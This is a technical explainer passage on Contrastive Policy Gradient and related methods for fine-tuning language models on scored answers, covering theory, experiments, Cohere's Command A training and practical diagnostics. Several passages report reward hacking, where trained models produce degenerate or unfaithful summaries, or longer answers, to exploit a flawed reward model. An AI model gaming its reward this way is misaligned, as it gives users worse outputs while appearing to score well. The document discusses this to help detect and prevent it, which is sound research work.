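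C stands for coverage. The shortfall equals β times the KL divergence of π̂ from π*, which is an average over answers generated by π̂. The loss is an average over answers in the data, and coverage limits how much larger the KL average can be than the loss. The χ² divergence measures coverage. It equals the sum of p²/q over all outcomes, minus 1, where p is the policy's probability of an outcome and q is that outcome's share of the data. In the bandit, it is 6.2 for the optimal policy and 12.3 for a policy that always picks the best arm. Both numbers would be infinite if the best arm never occurred in the data.

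The bound uses the worst value of C among all the candidate policies, a requirement known as all-policy coverage. It considers every candidate because the loss does not directly limit the probability of answers missing from the data, so training could end at any candidate that fits the pairs. For a real language model, some candidates write text unlike anything in the dataset, so the bound is of little use for calculating how many pairs a developer needs. It does suggest that many near-identical answers are less useful than a smaller number that includes the kinds of answers the policy may move towards.

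A slightly lower baseline relaxes the requirement. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) studied tuning the baseline without the KL penalty. Cao and colleagues add the penalty and set the baseline a small amount δ below the mean regularised reward. As explained above, this adds δ times a supervised fine-tuning step on the data. It pushes good answers up more and bad answers down less, and keeps the policy closer to the dataset.

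Cao and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the result is equivalent to choosing the policy that does best under the most pessimistic reward function still compatible with the scores. An answer that nobody has scored is therefore not assumed to be good. Their new bound compares π̂ with any chosen policy, and the data need to cover only that policy. If the dataset covers the optimal policy well, poor coverage of other policies no longer matters.

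The shift their theorem prescribes is tiny. With two answers per prompt, it is 1/(4√n), or 0.0025 for 10,000 prompts. It also moves the point where training settles slightly away from π*. In the bandit, the data cover every arm but come mostly from the worst one, so any such shift would do harm by pulling the policy towards that arm.

### One answer per prompt or several

CoPG needs a dataset with at least two different answers to each prompt, scored by the same reward function. Flet-Berliac and colleagues say these answers can come from a fixed dataset, the current policy, another model, or a replay buffer, which stores answers from earlier in training. The two answers in a pair may also come from different sources, such as a collection of good human answers and a replay buffer.

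Developers may also pair answers by score, such as the best and worst of five. The two answers are then not independent draws, so the averaged gradient formula above does not apply. But the squared loss of every pair is still zero at π*, so π* remains the optimum as long as the selected pairs connect all the answers.

Many records contain just one answer per prompt, such as a chat reply with a user's rating. CoPG cannot use them, because it needs the second answer as a stand-in for the unknown β·ln Z. Direct Reward Optimization (DRO), from Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), instead trains a value network V(x) to estimate this quantity, and minimises

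(R_β(y) − V(x))²

Richemond and colleagues found that sharing parameters between the policy and the value network hurt the results. DRO therefore needs a second network with its own optimiser memory, as Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) point out in *ShiQ*. The gradients of the two networks also need different scaling.

ShiQ, whose developers include several of CoPG's, avoids the second network by using the model's logits. Adding the same number to all the logits at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the overall level of the logits is free to carry other information. ShiQ trains it to represent the value. Let v_t be the logarithm of the sum of exp(logit) over all possible tokens at position t, and v_t,ref the same quantity for the reference model. When there is one reward for the whole answer, the loss at position t is

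(R(y) − β·ln π(y_≥t)/π_ref(y_≥t) − β·(v_t − v_t,ref))²

where y_≥t is the rest of the answer from token t onwards, and its probabilities are conditional on the text before it. The full loss adds up these squares over all positions. At the first position, the formula is the DRO loss with β·(v_1 − v_1,ref) in place of V(x). ShiQ can also use rewards that arrive partway through an answer or conversation, whereas CoPG adds them all up into one score. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, likewise reads values from the logits and works with one answer per prompt. On mathematical reasoning it matched or surpassed PPO and GRPO.

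Clavier and colleagues compared ShiQ with CoPG on a three-armed bandit, where both found the optimum, ShiQ slightly sooner. They also tested the methods on a 5 × 5 grid in which an agent walks to a corner. Both succeeded when the corner held a single reward of 7. When the researchers split the reward into 4 on an intermediate square and 3 in the corner, only ShiQ consistently collected both. Clavier and colleagues attribute the failure of CoPG and DPO to their reliance on rewards at the end. In principle, CoPG could learn from the total of 7, so the test is stronger evidence about the use of intermediate rewards than about CoPG's optimum.

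For chat, the team fine-tuned Cohere's 7-billion-parameter Command R7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and scored its answers to 128 validation prompts with a reward model. ShiQ and CoPG achieved similar rewards at similar KL divergences. DPO and a DRO variant without a value network achieved lower rewards, though the variant's result is only weak evidence about the full DRO method. On UltraFeedback, another collection of scored answers, ShiQ and CoPG again performed alike, while DPO reached similar rewards but moved much further from the reference model. ShiQ's extra complexity thus brought no visible gain over CoPG when two scored answers were available and the reward came only at the end.

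ShiQ raised the total reward more than CoPG or a multi-turn version of DPO did on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls software functions over several turns of a conversation. Clavier and colleagues trained on 160 conversations and tested on 40, with a reward for each turn. With 40 test conversations, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the size of ShiQ's advantage is uncertain. A simplified ShiQ with one squared term per turn, instead of one per token, performed as well as the full version. The benefit therefore seems to come from knowing which turn earned each reward, with little added by working token by token.

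## Training with CoPG and checking the result

### Summarising Reddit posts

Flet-Berliac and colleagues tested CoPG on a language model by training it to summarise Reddit posts. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and the TL;DR dataset, which contains posts with human-written summaries and pairs of summaries that people compared. They first fine-tuned the model on the human-written summaries to get the reference model. Then they trained a reward model on the comparisons. It gave the human-preferred summary the higher score in 89.1% of the training comparisons and 72.8% of the held-out ones.

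The team treated this reward model as the true measure of quality because they wanted to know whether CoPG could raise a given reward, good or bad. CoPG learned from both summaries' scores in each pair. For DPO and IPO, the summary with the higher score became the winner, regardless of the original human label. Each method trained for two epochs (passes through the data), or about 1,200 steps of 128 pairs. Every 50 steps, the model wrote summaries of 128 held-out posts and the reward model scored them.

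The team tried six values of β per method, from 0.01 to 1 for CoPG and DPO and from 0.003 to 0.3 for IPO. CoPG worked well between 0.03 and 0.1 and reached its highest reward at 0.06. With a larger β, the policy stayed close to the reference model and gained less reward, and with a smaller β, training became unstable and the reward fell. DPO behaved similarly and did best at 0.1. IPO did best at 0.01 and showed no marked collapse in the range tested.

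They then repeated the runs with the best β for each method and scored summaries of 1,024 posts. CoPG's reward rose fastest and stayed highest, followed by IPO and then DPO. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no table of final scores.

The three best values of β are not directly comparable. At β = 0.01, IPO trains every pair towards a log-ratio gap of 50. At β = 0.06, CoPG trains a pair towards a gap of 50 if its rewards differ by 3, but towards a gap of 17 if they differ by 1.

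### Why DPO came last

In theory, DPO optimises the reward if its labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Flet-Berliac and colleagues argue that the labels did follow it, because the reward model had ranked the pairs. They argue that DPO still fell short because it would need to see the same summaries ranked many times.

But ranking by score gives the same winner every time, so repeating the comparison would add no information, and DPO would still have no finite target for the gap. The theory requires labels drawn at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, as in the team's bandit experiment.

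A fairer version of DPO would use these probabilities directly. With p = σ(ΔR), the loss

−p·ln σ(β·Δ) − (1 − p)·ln σ(−β·Δ)

is lowest at β·Δ = ΔR, which is also CoPG's target. This is InfoNCA with two answers and α = 1. Without such a run, the experiment can't separate the benefit of knowing the reward difference from any benefit of the squared loss. It does support a practical conclusion: a developer who already has scores may lose reward by reducing them to rankings.

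### Reward gained for distance moved

The team also compared the methods on HH, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They followed the same procedure, except that they used the preferred answers for supervised fine-tuning. At each evaluation they scored 1,024 answers and plotted the rewards against the KL divergence from the reference model. CoPG reached higher rewards at lower divergence than DPO and IPO, and DPO moved away from the reference model most readily.

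The plot shows each method at only one β, which the team chose based on final reward. The curves therefore come from just three training runs, and DPO might have offered a better trade-off with a larger β. In later experiments with Command R7B, CoPG also reached a higher reward than DPO on HH. This makes the result more credible, though some of the same researchers ran those experiments.

Both 2024 experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and evaluated it only with a learned reward model. No people compared the final summaries. The experiments also had no online baseline. Flet-Berliac and colleagues left out policy gradient and PPO because these methods do not work on a fixed dataset of unknown origin. But the reward model could have scored new answers at any time, so a run with RLOO would have shown how much reward the team gave up by training offline.

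### CoPG in Command A

Cohere later used CoPG in several parts of Command A's training. After initial supervised fine-tuning, the company trained six expert models, for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, document retrieval, and general long-context work. It merged them by taking a weighted average of their parameters. It then trained six more experts from the merged model, using reinforcement learning or preference losses, and merged these as well. Training finished with a "polishing" phase aimed at style and human preferences.

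| Part of training | Method | Training signal | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | SRPO | human ratings | not given |
| Tool use | offline CoPG | majority vote of at least three annotators | not given |
| Code | offline CoPG | unit tests and preference pairs | 0.06 |
| Mathematics and reasoning | offline CoPG | human ratings, or correct and incorrect solutions | not given |
| Safety | IPO | preference pairs | 0.03 |
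| Multilingual use | DPO | human and synthetic preference pairs | 0.2 |
| Polishing | SRPO alternating with online CoPG | reward model, with extra preference pairs for SRPO | not given |

For code, the reward was the share of unit tests that a program passed, with at least four tests per program. An answer with no valid code block received −1, which penalised missing code heavily. With β = 0.06, the target gap between such an answer and a program that fails every test is 16.7, the same as the gap between a program that fails every test and one that passes them all.

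Cohere added preference pairs to teach coding style and documentation. It does not say what rewards it assigned to these pairs or to the annotators' votes on tool use. If it gave every winner one fixed score and every loser another, CoPG was equivalent to IPO on that data, up to the choice of β.

The code expert trained at a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and Cohere took three measures to keep the run stable:

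- It started from a merged model, which was more stable and gave better results than starting from a single fine-tuned one.
- It interspersed CoPG with steps of ordinary supervised learning on high-quality code.
- It merged the trained model with the model from which the run had started.

The reasoning expert used the same learning rate. Wrong labels did more harm in this training than in supervised fine-tuning, where Cohere found that strict filtering for correctness was unnecessary. If a checker marks a wrong solution as correct, it reverses the preference, and training makes the correct solution less likely.

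SRPO, or Self-improving Robust Preference Optimisation, is another method developed at Cohere. It trains a policy π that writes an answer y₁ and a second policy π† that revises it into y₂:

min over π, max over π† of E[P(y₂ beats y₁) − β·KL(π†‖π_ref) + β·KL(π‖π_ref)]

The reviser is trained to produce an answer that people would prefer to the original, and the writer is trained to leave no room for improvement. Both are penalized for moving away from the reference model. For instruction following, Cohere compared SRPO with DPO, IPO and an older preference loss called SLiC, and SRPO did best. Cohere does not mention CoPG in that comparison. For safety, IPO and DPO performed similarly, and SLiC gave a worse balance between refusing too much and too little.

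During polishing, Cohere alternated between SRPO on stored pairs and CoPG on new answers, with two answers per prompt. It reports that a regression in one phase tended to disappear in the next, and that the alternation helped limit reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward. The online phases also included a supervised loss and an additional penalty for moving away from the reference policy. CoPG on two new answers has the same gradient as RLOO, so these phases provide little evidence about whether CoPG can learn from old data.

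Polishing as a whole had a large effect. In blind comparisons with GPT-4o, the model's win rate, as judged by human annotators, rose from 43.2% to 50.4% on general prompts, from 41.4% to 51.4% on reasoning and from 30.0% to 46.8% on code. But polishing also included SRPO and supervised fine-tuning on the best of four generated answers, and Cohere reports no experiment that isolates CoPG's contribution, either to polishing or to the code, reasoning and tool-use experts. Command A shows that CoPG can be part of a successful training process for a large commercial model, but it is unknown whether DPO or IPO would have done as well in its place.

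At the end of July, Cohere (2025) announced Command A Vision, its first commercial model that accepts images as well as text. *Introducing Command A Vision* again lists online CoPG among several reinforcement-learning algorithms used in training. Cohere says it trained Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model from May 2026, with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but doesn't name an algorithm. The model card from Cohere Labs, the company's research arm, doesn't name one either, so it is unclear whether Cohere still uses CoPG.

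### Choosing β

β has to suit the scale of the reward, so the use of 0.06 in both the TL;DR experiment and Command A's code training does not make it a sensible default. The code reward runs from −1 to 1, while the scale of a learned reward model depends on how its developers trained it.

Suppose two 40-token summaries differ in reward by 1. With β = 0.06, the target gap is 16.7. If the better summary accounted for the whole gap, its tokens would have to become about 1.5 times as likely on average. With β = 0.01, the target gap is 100, and its tokens would have to become about 12 times as likely on average. This is impossible for any token that already has a probability above 1/12, so most of the gap has to come from making the worse summary less likely. A developer can use this kind of calculation to rule out unreasonable values of β before starting a sweep.

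The sweep has to include generation. When β was too low in the TL;DR runs, the reward of new summaries dropped while the validation loss showed no sign of overfitting. The validation loss measures how well the policy fits the reward gaps between stored answers, and a policy can fit those gaps but still generate quite different text. Flet-Berliac and colleagues conclude that evaluation requires generating answers even when training does not. They generated 128 summaries every 50 steps, far fewer than online training, which needs two new answers per prompt at every step.

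### Signs of failure

Both answers in a pair can become less likely without changing the loss. With ΔR = 1 and β = 0.06, the loss is zero whether the two log-ratios are 8.3 and −8.3 or −20 and −36.7. In the second case, even the better answer is about 500 million times less likely than under the reference model, and its lost probability has gone to other text, which may never have been scored.

A training program already calculates these log-ratios, so it can easily record their averages. A fall is not always a problem, because under the optimal policy an answer's log-ratio is (R(y) − β·ln Z)/β, which is negative for every answer whose reward is below β·ln Z. If both answers in a pair are poor, both should become less likely. A steep fall in the log-ratios of good answers is a warning sign, especially when the scores of newly generated answers fall too.

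Adding a supervised loss on good answers counteracts this drift by raising their absolute probability. Cohere did this in its code training and in polishing. The extra loss may not always be necessary. Lanchantin and colleagues added one to online and semi-online DPO on mathematics and saw no benefit. They attribute this to the winning answers not having lost much probability without it.

A rising reward can be misleading. Flet-Berliac and colleagues noticed signs of reward hacking after two epochs. In the clearest example they print, DPO's summary of a post ends in a long string of question and exclamation marks. CoPG's summaries of the same post remained readable, but the last one omits the writer's request for advice on how to improve, which the first included. In their other example, the writer asks when it is time to let go of a relationship. After 300 steps, all three models produce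 summaries in which she says she knows she needs to break up, though she does not state this in the post.

Only the KL penalty in the loss protects against a faulty reward, so it helps to check the result with a judge not used in training, such as a person or an independently trained reward model. It also helps to test the model on other tasks. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained their Llama model with online DPO on chat prompts alone, its Math500 score fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat and mathematics raised the score to 57.3% and also improved the chat results.

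### Answer length

Answers that become much longer or shorter during training can be a sign of trouble. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, answers grew longer because the reward model favoured length, so the researchers selected the version of the model with the best length-adjusted reward. In their mathematics experiments, answers sometimes became drastically shorter when they kept the reference model fixed and sped up training, and the validation reward also fell.

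Length also affects the loss directly, because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens. In its implementation of SRPO, Cohere follows a 2024 proposal by Grinsztajn and colleagues and averages the log-probabilities over the tokens of each answer. It describes no such averaging for CoPG, where the change would move the optimum. If |y| is the number of tokens in y, the averaged loss is zero when

ln π(y)/π_ref(y) = |y|·(R(y) − c)/β

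where c is the same for all answers to the prompt. Of two answers with equal rewards above c, one that is twice as long would then have twice the log-ratio. Below c, the longer answer would lose more. The solution is no longer the policy π* that maximises the original objective, and β would need to be larger by roughly the length of a typical answer to keep the log-ratios at a similar size.

### When new answers are worth their cost

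The best evidence on this question comes from DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues found that on mathematics, training on fresh answers clearly beat training on a fixed dataset, and refreshing the model that generated them every 100 updates was enough. The difference was larger on chat, where they trained on 1,000 user prompts with a learned reward model, and a version of GPT-4 judged the answers on two benchmarks.

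| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate (%) | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| DPO, fixed answers | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, generating model refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, refreshed every update | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Offline training achieved about half of the possible gain on AlpacaEval and about a quarter on Arena-Hard. Refreshing the answers every 10 updates came close to fully online training. Refreshing them every 100 updates had worked on mathematics, but was too unstable with the chat settings, where 32 updates covered all the prompts. How old the answers can be therefore depends on the task and the training settings.

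CoPG may respond differently because, unlike DPO, it uses the scores. But the most likely reason for the gap is that as the policy improves, it moves towards answers that the fixed dataset doesn't contain, and this applies to both methods. Flet-Berliac and colleagues expected CoPG to benefit from fresh answers, and Cohere's choice to use it online in polishing is consistent with that.

A developer can start CoPG on existing scored answers, then refresh the data by having the trained model write new answers, scoring them and continuing with the same loss. Between refreshes, many machines can generate answers in parallel without waiting for each model update, which avoids much of the delay in fully online training. Frequent refreshes make sense when scoring is quick and easy, as with unit tests or a reward model. If each score requires a human expert or a slow experiment, a few large refreshes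 are more practical. If the scores came from a source that no longer exists, such as an old annotation project, the developer can train only on the stored answers unless a new reward model can reproduce those scores well enough.
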